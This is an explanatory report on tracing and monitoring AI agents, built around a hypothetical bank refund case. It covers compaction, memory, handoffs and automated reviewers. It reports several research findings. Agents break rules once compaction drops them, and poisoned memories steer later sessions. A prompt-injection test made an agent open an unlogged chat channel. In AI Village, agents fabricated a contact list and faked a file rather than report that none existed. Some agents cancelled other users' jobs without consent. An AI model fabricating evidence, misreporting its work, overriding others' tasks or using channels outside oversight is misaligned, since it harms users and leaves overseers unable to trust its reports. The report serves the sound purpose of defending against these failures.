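Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests, and it studied only its own models. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task, which probably lowers the share of irreversible actions. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. If the bank's share were as low, it could check every irreversible call before it ran. An agent that mainly pays refunds and emails hotels would probably have a much higher share, so the bank should measure its own share before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

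## Memory and the need to record what the agent knew

An investigator can learn from a complete log of tool calls that the bank's agents refunded £240, but not that an old note about a copied card was probably the deciding factor. To explain a decision like this, the investigator also needs to know what text the model could read at the time, which depends on what the agent kept from earlier steps and sessions.

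### Kinds of state

| State | Example at the bank | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, the customer's message and recent results | One model call |
| Session history | Everything so far in the same conversation | Until the harness shortens or deletes it |
| Long-term store | The note about the copied card | Across sessions, until someone changes it |
| Workspace files | A half-finished list of disputed payments | As long as the workspace exists |
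| Saved procedures | Steps for handling hotel disputes, saved after an earlier case | Until someone replaces them |

The model can read only the context window, so the other kinds of state affect a decision mostly when the harness copies them into that window, and the copy may be incomplete. For instance, OpenAI's development kit lets developers trim the stored history before each model call, so a saved conversation doesn't prove what the model read.

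*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, also counts permissions, login credentials, unfinished commitments and scheduled triggers as state. A stored login may still work long after the customer meant it to lapse. Ding and colleagues regard a corrupted procedure as far more dangerous than a corrupted fact, because the agent may carry out the procedure directly.

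### Compaction

Other agents' harnesses also shorten long conversations, as Codex's does. Most harnesses do this through compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. Sessions can be very long. One that *ContextEcho* (2026) uses to test coding models has 9,643 steps.

According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a summary is a new text whose wording can change what seems settled or important. "The hotel is checking whether it charged guests twice" might become "the hotel charged guests twice". *KVMem* (2026) expresses a further problem in symbols. If C is the compaction method, two different histories can have the same summary:

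C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

In one history, the hotel replied that it had no record of the customer, and in the other it never replied. "Contacted hotel, booking not confirmed" would be a fair summary of both, so an investigator who had only the summary couldn't tell which had happened.

Sometimes even the summary is unreadable. OpenAI describes the encrypted item its service produces as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Advanced API Usage*, by the AI company xAI, tells developers that they can safely drop the original messages after compaction. This is reasonable advice for keeping an agent running, but a bank that followed it would destroy its best evidence of what the agent knew.

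Compaction can also remove the agent's rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the harness's prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction barely changed task scores. A bank that monitored only whether its agent finished its work might therefore not notice that the agent had lost some of its rules.

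Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions from users. The next summary kept about 81% of the instructions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone.

The cheating observed in the study began before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing rules causes bad behaviour. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested that link more directly. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request to break it. No model broke the rule while the full history was in its context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. A closer check of 81 compacted runs found that the rule had survived in 18 and was missing from 63. The agent obeyed the rule in all 18 and broke it in 40% of the 63.

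Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and the models in both studies are now several versions old, so the rates may be lower in current products. But two of Chen's other results are useful for anyone designing an agent:

- Compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness preserves. Adding the rule back after each compaction also prevented violations.
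- The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

The bank should therefore keep its refund rules in the standing instructions and record which model wrote each summary. It should also save the full history before each compaction. Salle and colleagues found that giving agents access to their full saved history did not improve their work, but an investigator would still need it.

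### The same request on different days

Suppose two customers send the bank identical messages a month apart, and the agent refunds one and questions the other. Chance may explain the difference, since a model's output is usually partly random. The provider may also have updated the model, or the bank may have changed the instructions or tools. If the model, instructions and tools all stayed the same, the agent's memory may have changed.

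In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory by giving eight models 105 invented professional tasks and changing the stored memories while keeping each request the same. In one task, an agent must merge a large product catalogue for a user who likes to skim novels. The reading habit is irrelevant, but it can lead the agent to choose a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

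For each task, Dabas and colleagues measured the share of important settings that were worse than with no memories. With neutral memories, the average was 5% to 12%, depending on the model. With memories of an irrelevant habit or preference, it was 38% to 83%. These are worst-case figures, because they refined the tasks to maximize the effect. When they swapped in memories written for other tasks, the effect fell by 15% in one model and 59% in another.

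Each of these tool calls could look valid in a log. An investigator would need to see the agent's memories to suspect a problem, and could then test the effect of a memory with a similar experiment. If the dispute agent issued a refund in 18 of 20 reruns with the old note and in 4 of 20 without it, the note probably influenced the original decision. The test requires the rest of the original context, unchanged, and the same version of the model, which the provider may stop offering.

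### What to record

Reconstructing a past decision calls for three kinds of log entry:

- **Each memory write:** the old and new text, the time, the agent and session responsible, and the source. The entry should also show whether the text is a quotation, a summary or the model's own inference.
- **Each memory read:** the time, the search that prompted it, and the identifier, version and original source of every record returned.
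- **Each model call:** the full context or enough to rebuild it, and the versions of the model, instructions and tool definitions in force.

The first two entries largely follow *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adds that a record can influence a decision without supporting it. A log of reads shows that the false note was in the context, but not whether it changed the outcome or whether it was good evidence.

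Version numbers for stored records are easy to overlook. If an employee corrects a note and the store overwrites the old text, the identifier in last month's log will lead to the corrected note, and the agent's decision will look inexplicable. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by only ever adding entries to its logs. The software reconstructs the current state by replaying the entries in order, so an investigator could stop the replay at the moment of a decision to see what was stored then.

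Saving the full context at every call is simple but wasteful, because each context repeats most of the one before. If a run has n calls and each adds t tokens, the full contexts contain t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, while the additions alone contain t × n. For 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the full contexts contain about 5 million tokens and the additions 100,000. The bank could save only the additions if the harness also logged everything it trimmed or summarised. A hash of each full context would let an investigator confirm that the rebuilt context matched the original exactly.

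Existing memory products may not supply all of this. Every memory system that Wang and colleagues reviewed had some support for tracing writes and reads, but none could fully handle conflicting records or check a memory against its evidence.

### A false note and a later refund

On 3 March, a customer disputes a payment to the Harbour Hotel, and the dispute agent emails the hotel. The hotel replies that it is checking whether its card machine charged some guests twice. The agent saves a note: "Harbour Hotel charged guests twice. Refund disputes without contacting it." The hotel later finds that its machine was working properly, but nobody corrects the note.

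On 4 April, another customer disputes a £310 payment to the same hotel. The agent finds the note and passes the case to the refund agent, which pays. The customer had in fact stayed there. With a good log, an investigator can start from the payment and work back up this table:

| Date | Event | Identifiers in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The hotel's email arrives | Result R18, trace a41f |
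| 3 March | The dispute agent saves the note | Note N57 version 1, source R18, trace a41f |
| 4 April | The dispute agent searches its memory | N57 version 1, trace d90b |
| 4 April | The refund agent takes over | Trace d90b |
| 4 April | The refund agent pays £310 | Payment P902, trace d90b |

The note's identifier is the only link between the two traces. The investigator can also use it to find every other decision made after an agent read the note. Ding and colleagues argue that every action should link back to the records behind it, so that anyone who finds a bad record can identify a limited set of decisions to repair. In the research they surveyed, they found less work on undoing the effects of a bad record than on any other stage of memory.

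Suppose the bank deletes its logs after 30 days, so the entries from 3 March are gone by the time of the second dispute. The April log still shows that the agent read N57, and the note is still in the store. But without the email, the investigator can't tell whether the agent misread an honest message, the hotel gave false information, or the message contained hostile instructions. The bank would need to respond differently to each. It also couldn't find any other notes the agent had based on the same email. If the store doesn't record who wrote each note, the investigator can't even rule out that an employee wrote this one.

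A fixed deletion period therefore works badly for agents with long-term memory. The bank could instead keep the source of each note for as long as the note is in use, and for some time after the last decision based on it. If privacy rules require the bank to delete the source sooner, it could also delete the note or mark it as unverifiable.

### Who holds the record

The bank may not hold all these records itself. OpenAI compares three ways of building an agent with its services, which differ in where they store the agent's state.

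| | Agents API | Agents SDK | Responses API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent loop | OpenAI | The bank | The bank, with optional help from OpenAI |
| Where session state is | With OpenAI | In the bank's storage or with OpenAI | In the bank's storage or with OpenAI |
| Where the agent works on files | In a sandbox run by OpenAI or the bank, if there is one | In the bank's systems or a supplier's sandbox | In the bank's own environment |

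With the Agents API, the bank would depend on OpenAI for the session history. It would need to export the traces before deleting a session, because deletion removes the session from the API. If the bank ran its own sandbox, the record would be split between the bank and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Architecture* says that OpenAI maintains the session, while the customer is responsible for preserving files in the sandbox.

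OpenAI saves each response from the Responses API for 30 days by default, but developers can turn this off. Responses attached to a stored conversation don't have the 30-day limit. In the hotel case, a bank that relied on the default and kept no copies would have lost the March responses two days before the second dispute. OpenAI also keeps logs, usually for up to 30 days, to detect abuse and enforce its own policies, but the bank couldn't count on getting them.

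Yet another company may hold the agent's long-term memory. In an example research agent from OpenAI, the development kit handles the session history, while separate tools save lasting findings in an Oracle product. Before launch, the bank could choose one test decision and try to reconstruct it from every supplier's records, because gaps would be much easier to fix then than after a complaint.

### What a monitor misses between sessions

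Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts, and it can undermine what Lassiter and Bent call temporal coherence. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several forms. Repeated summarising can alter the meaning of stored facts, an agent can save and reuse a poor method, and biases that accumulate in memory can lead it to depart from its original instructions. The paper measures the first form by converting the current memory and a trusted reference into lists of numbers and calculating the distance between them. The bank would need such a reference, and it could still miss an important change, such as a missing "not", if the distance was small.

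There is little good evidence on how quickly deployed agents drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and sped up over time. But these results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The experiments on compaction tested real models, so they are stronger evidence that behaviour can change within a session.

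Corrupted memory has the same delayed effect. Chu describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can alter an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted false records 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that develop across sessions, so it is hard to say how well existing defences work against them.

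A monitor that examines one session at a time would probably approve the agent's actions in both sessions of the hotel case. In March, the agent read an email and saved a plausible note, and no money moved. In April, it followed a note from the bank's own store and paid an amount below the approval limit. To connect the two sessions, the monitor would need to know that the note came from an outside email. The shared record of facts that Kaptein and colleagues propose could include the note's origin, and a policy could then hold any refund based mainly on an unverified note.

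Drift is also hard to see within a session, in this case because the change is spread over many sessions. Suppose the agent contacts the hotel in 80% of disputes, and that share falls by one percentage point a week. After 40 weeks it contacts the hotel in 40% of disputes. No single case looks wrong, because skipping the email was sometimes reasonable from the start, and a comparison with the previous week shows almost no change. To detect the drift, the bank would have to compare current behaviour with a fixed earlier period. It could also rerun the same old cases every month with the agent's current memory. If the results changed while the model, instructions and tools stayed the same, the bank would check the memory first.

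## Handoffs and the tracing of responsibility between agents

The payment system's ledger lists only the refund agent for the mistaken £240 refund, although the dispute agent made the decision. To find out why the bank paid, an investigator has to trace the case from the refund agent back to the dispute agent that handed it over.

### Handoffs and agents as tools

An agent can involve another agent in two ways. In a handoff, the receiving agent takes control, continues the task and usually replies to the user itself. When an agent instead calls another as a tool, the called agent returns a result and the calling agent keeps control. IMDA gives the example of a supervisor agent that calls a specialist for a certain task.

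The choice affects who can catch a mistake. If the dispute agent had called the refund agent as a tool, it would have received the result and could have checked it before anyone wrote to the customer. After a handoff, the dispute agent takes no further part, so only the refund agent or the harness can check the result.

A handoff and a tool call can look alike in a trace. In the trace of the disputed payment, the refund agent's span sits beneath the dispute agent's, as it would if the dispute agent had called the refund agent as a tool. The main sign of a tool call would be a further model call by the dispute agent after the refund agent had finished. It is safer to record the type of transfer explicitly, as OpenAI's development kit does by listing handoffs separately from tool calls.

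### Three common patterns

IMDA describes three simple multi-agent arrangements, which developers can combine. In a sequential system, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor system, one agent coordinates specialists and calls them as tools. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand off to one another when needed.

| Pattern | Task passed on | Context passed on | Authority | What can be lost |
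|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The next stage | The previous agent's output | Each stage uses its own permissions | Doubts about the evidence |
| Supervisor | A subtask | Whatever the supervisor includes | The supervisor keeps control | Limits in the user's request |
| Swarm | The rest of the task | Often the conversation so far, plus shared files | Control moves with the task | Responsibility for the overall result |

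Sequential systems are prone to false confidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Reid and colleagues cite a study of another pipeline, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

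A supervisor can lose part of the request when it writes instructions for a specialist. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found that delegated subtasks often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. An investigator with only the specialist's log would find that the specialist followed its instructions correctly.

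In swarms, agents can also influence one another through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A log of messages would not fully explain this, because the mistake spread through the file. An investigator would also need to know which agent created the file and what source it used.

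### What a handoff record needs

A record of the handoff in the refund case might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Dispute agent, version 3.2, running copy D17 |
| Receiver | Refund agent, version 1.8, running copy R05 |
| Type and reason | Handoff, because the dispute agent concluded that a refund was due |
| Context passed | The full text of the one-line summary |
| Permissions delegated | One refund of up to £240 to the customer's account, under refund rule 12 |
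| Shared identifier | H204, in both agents' logs |

The bank may run many copies of the refund agent at once, so the name and version alone don't show which copy received the case. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish between running copies.

The sender and the receiver should each log the handoff under the shared identifier. If H204 appears only in the sender's log, the refund agent may never have received the case. Comparing a hash of the context in both entries would also show whether the harness had shortened the text in transit.

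Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what the receiving agent inferred from the message. Suppose the summary read, "Customer did not make the £240 hotel payment." The refund agent might treat this as the result of an investigation, when it was based only on the customer's claim and an old note. If the refund agent logged "fraud confirmed", an investigator could see where the claim was first treated as fact.

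Handoffs with predefined fields, which Reid and colleagues call structured handoffs, can prevent some of these misunderstandings. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes on the request as plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the departure airport and cabin class fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

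The bank's form could include the field "merchant contacted", and the harness could refuse any handoff in which the answer was "no". Ideally, the harness would fill in this field from the log of tool calls, because the model might get it wrong. A form also covers only the questions its designers thought of. The bank's form might have no field for the age of a stored note, for example, so the record should still link to everything the dispute agent read.

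### Delegated authority

With separate agents, the bank can give each one only the permissions it needs. The dispute agent can read customer files, but only the refund agent can make payments. This separation offers little protection if the refund agent makes every payment the dispute agent requests. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: an agent that lacks a permission can still use it through an agent that has it. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

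Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each transfer and checking it again before every privileged action. They add that agents can't delegate more authority than they have. On a strict reading, this means the dispute agent can't authorise a refund. The authority must come from the bank, through something like refund rule 12 in the table above, and the handoff only identifies a case to which the rule may apply. If the record didn't cite the rule, an investigator could easily think the dispute agent's request had authorised the refund.

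Authority can also outlast the agent that passed it on. If someone shuts down a supervisor agent, the sub-agents it started may keep running without oversight. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down a supervisor should also shut down its sub-agents, with time limits as a backup. To check that this worked, the bank would need to log which agent started each sub-agent and when each one stopped.

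The chain should end with a person or team that is answerable for the task, however many agents it passes through.

### When the other agent belongs to another organisation

Suppose the hotel also has an agent, which answers the bank's emails about bookings. Neither organisation can now reconstruct the whole exchange from its own records. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations according to how much common governance the agents have:

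- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations follow an agreed set of rules, for instance on a shared marketplace.
- **Open environments:** the agents meet without any shared rules, as they might on the public internet.

A bank may leave singular governance without noticing, because a customer or supplier can start using an agent where the bank expected a person.

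Under federated governance, the organisations can agree on how to join their records. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system for identifying agents and the organisations behind them, and a shared log that nobody can alter undetected. Each organisation would also digitally sign its own agents' records. By signing the record that its agent checked the booking, the hotel would commit itself to that record's accuracy, which would matter in a later dispute, though the signature would not prove that the check took place.

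Even joined records can mislead if the organisations use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as one example. A hotel might use it for a payment that the card network approved, while the bank uses it for a payment that the customer agreed to. If the hotel's agent reported that the £240 payment was "authorised", the bank's agent could wrongly reject a genuine fraud claim. A shared vocabulary would help, as would requiring both agents to state the terms in a fixed format before either commits.

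Mistakes across organisations are also harder to reverse. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 and then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

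In open environments, no organisation can require every agent to have an identity, and an agent that behaves badly can return under a new one. Technical standards for digital credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues note that no issuer for agents is widely trusted. The bank can rely only on its own records in these environments, so it should keep a full copy of every message an outside agent sends.

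Shekkizhar and colleagues tested agents that worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. In more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, they found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some final reports described a document as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. In other runs, the two sides filed conflicting records of the same matter.

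Without logs of what each agent did, an outsider could not tell a false "not provided" from a deliberate lie. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the results don't show how common these failures are in real use. But they suggest the bank shouldn't expect its agent to check the hotel's claims unprompted. The harness could require a second source or mark each claim as unverified in the handoff record.

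### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a bad outcome and at which step. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a precise definition of a decisive step. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive if:

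Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the refund case, the dispute agent's failure to contact the hotel was probably decisive. The refund agent's failure to question the summary may have been decisive too, but it came later, so the dispute agent's mistake would count as the cause. This convention suits a benchmark, which needs one correct answer per failure. The bank would probably want to fix both agents. It would also need to examine the earlier session that the outdated note came from.

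Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them. The researchers then tested whether a language model, mainly GPT-4o, could find the same answers. The table shows averages over two kinds of system, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original task.

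| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the agent was therefore the worst for finding the step, and no method found the step much more often than guessing would. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful when applied across many failures. In one multi-agent system, all three identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often. A bank could use such a method to decide which agent to improve first, but not to settle a complaint about one refund.

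*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by type. Its dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, and its taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups. System design problems made up 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and inadequate checking of the work 23.5%. Misalignment here includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Since design problems were the largest group, an investigator who always looks for an agent to blame will often miss the actual cause.

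These are early results, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o. More recent studies have mostly addressed narrower questions than which agent was to blame. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, checked agents' important claims against logs of what happened in each agent's environment. That method can show that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, without anyone having to judge which mistake was decisive. But it doesn't show how well current models would do on the original test.

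### When no agent takes responsibility

A team can also fail because every agent treats a problem as somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. The team had eight programmers and a project manager that divided up the work.

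In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within budget.

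With some models, teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, and with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 it was about 35 points lower. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same model on a different task.

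To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, whether any noticed the harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for the three behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to explain most of the gap in the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

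The study also tried several remedies. In the sepsis task, the results were:

| Remedy | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A safety lead, plus a written safety specification from the project manager | Closed it most reliably |
| A safety lead alone | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| A written safety specification alone | Modest and inconsistent |
| A group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
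| Review of each agent's work | Did not close it |
| Telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety | Did not close it |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and had authority to change any file in the project. The combined remedy was also the most reliable in the news task, although a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. An independent ethics lead had a similar benefit for Claude Opus 4.1 in a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals.

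Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks whose goals conflicted by design. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable for missed sepsis cases but may not be for every trade-off. Still, the remedy is easy enough for the bank to try. Neither the dispute agent nor the refund agent was responsible for checking whether the refund as a whole was justified. The bank could give one of them that job, along with authority to stop the payment, and log whether it made the check.

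### Agents that act for different users

Responsibility is harder to assign when each agent has its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where users had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Teams did worse as a group than the coordinator in all four settings.

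In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the budget could not cover them all. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

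Some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with interference usually had better group results than runs of the same scenario without it, so a monitor that tracked only the group's score could miss the harm to individual users. The log should record whose job an agent changed and whether that user's agent had agreed.

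In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. Sometimes the relevant facts were spread over several calls. With Opus 5, teams succeeded for 70.2% of patients in these cases and the coordinator for 84.6%. For 80% of the patients whom teams failed, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency by the end of the run, so missing information was usually not the reason. More communication did not always help, since Opus 5 did better overall when its agents could not message one another directly and relied on shared patient notes and the calendar.

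Paliskara and colleagues found that different remedies worked in different settings. A lead agent improved the results in the computing scenarios. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was better than the coordinator's 84.3%. The instructions were to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

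Failures like these may leave no faulty tool call or handoff for a monitor to find. In the clinic, the sign of trouble was that a patient recorded as urgent still had no appointment. The bank could keep a list of open disputes, each with a named agent responsible, and look for cases where new information has arrived but nothing has happened since.

### Coordination outside approved handoffs

A complete set of handoff records covers only the channels the bank knows about, and agents can end up using others. Reid and colleagues describe a security test in which researchers at Zenity Labs used hostile instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection. The agent then accepted and answered messages from a bot the researchers controlled, none of which would have appeared in a log of approved handoffs.

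The bank should therefore compare its handoff records with evidence from other systems, such as network traffic and changes to shared files. It could also look for actions that depend on information the agent had no recorded way of getting. If the refund agent used a booking number that appeared in none of its recorded inputs, the model might have invented the number, or the agent might have received it through an unlogged channel.

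## From logs to alerts and human intervention

A complete log of the £240 refund would not have stopped the payment unless a person or program had acted on it before the money left. IMDA gives three purposes for monitoring agents: stepping in during a run, finding the fault after an incident, and auditing at regular intervals. It advises organisations to choose their purposes before deciding what to log, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as payments and database changes.

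IMDA also recommends monitoring the messages between user and agent, the agent's tool calls, and the model's reasoning. Nobody can read all of this for every run, so software has to pick out the cases that deserve attention.

### Fixed thresholds

A threshold rule raises an alert when a count or value crosses a set limit. IMDA's examples are an agent that attempts unauthorised access and one that repeats a tool call too many times within a certain period. Such rules run fast and take little compute, and a reviewer can easily see why an alert occurred.

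Fixed limits work best on faults that have obvious signs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe result. The mistaken refund stayed within the limits, since every call succeeded and the amount was below £500. Fixed limits are also easy to exploit. A dishonest customer who learned that nobody checks refunds below £500 could keep every false claim under that amount.

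### Statistical anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares each run with past runs and flags those that look unusual, such as very long runs or runs that use tools in a strange order. Nobody has to write a rule for each fault, and some methods need no examples of failure. But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a method trained only on successful runs "models only what successful behavior looks like". An honest customer's odd case may trigger an alert, and a common fault may look normal. If the dispute agent usually failed to contact the hotel, a run in which it did so would be flagged.

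*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how early such methods can predict that a run will fail. It scored each detector by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score about 0.5. On 376 runs by coding agents, a model that used only the size of the run scored 0.79 a quarter of the way through, because failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another raised the score by 0.005, too little to distinguish from no improvement.

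On 660 runs in which agents served simulated customers, no detector reached 0.70, even with the finished trace. This is closer to the bank's situation, so the bank shouldn't expect much early warning from statistics alone. (The test also measured "a quarter of the way" against the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working.)

### Models that review other agents

A language model can also judge a trace against written criteria, such as "the agent contacted the merchant before deciding". It can catch errors that other methods miss because they depend on the meaning of the text, such as reliance on an outdated note. However, the reviewing model may accept the agent's own report of success or miss evidence in a long trace. It is also exposed to any hostile instructions in the trace.

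*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called Sauron, built to deal with the first two problems. One model searches the trace and the final state of the agent's environment, such as its saved files, and proposes claims about them. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

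To test Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in runs by a personal assistant and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron caught 97% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. Two other reviewers, given the full trace, caught 74% and 84% and wrongly flagged 7% and 13%. They did especially badly when the agent's account conflicted with the final state, for instance when an attempted save had changed nothing. A reviewer at the bank would therefore need access to the payment ledger as well as the trace.

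Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and all the runs came from one model doing one kind of work. Each review took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.21, so reviewing 10,000 runs a day would cost $2,100. Waiting 30 seconds before every tool call would be too slow, but a bank could easily delay a refund that long.

### How well models find errors in traces

*TRAIL*, published by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues in May 2025, is an early benchmark for this work. Four annotators with experience of software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from agents doing web research and others from agents fixing software. A reviewing model had to find the span containing each error and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a combined accuracy of only 11%.

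Two 2026 studies report much better results, but they use different scores. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of flagged errors that matched the annotations. Sanayei and colleagues report the share of annotated errors that the reviewer found. If a run has ten errors and a reviewer flags one of them and nothing else, the reviewer gets 100% on the first score and 10% on the second.

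| Study | Method | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madvil and colleagues (flags that were right) | GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace | 15% | 1% |
| | GPT-5.4 checks spans separately, plus the run as a whole | 62% | 64% |
| Sanayei and colleagues (errors found) | GPT-5.6 Sol reads the whole trace | 22% | 4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron | 44% | 10% |

In both studies, the same model did far better when software divided the trace into smaller pieces. A bank could therefore gain more from changing how its current model reviews traces than from buying a newer one. But Sauron's 10% figure for software traces means that it missed nine in ten of the annotated errors, or found them but gave the wrong place or type.

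Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Madvil and colleagues found that when an agent made the same malformed tool call several times, the annotators sometimes assigned the error to the model's span and sometimes to the tool's. They also found that some error types had overlapping definitions. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore probably score below 100%.

Finding the step that caused a failure is a separate test. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 126 of the failed multi-agent runs on which GPT-4o had done little better than guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the decisive step in 45% to 50% of those runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. That is a large improvement, but it leaves about half the causes unidentified.

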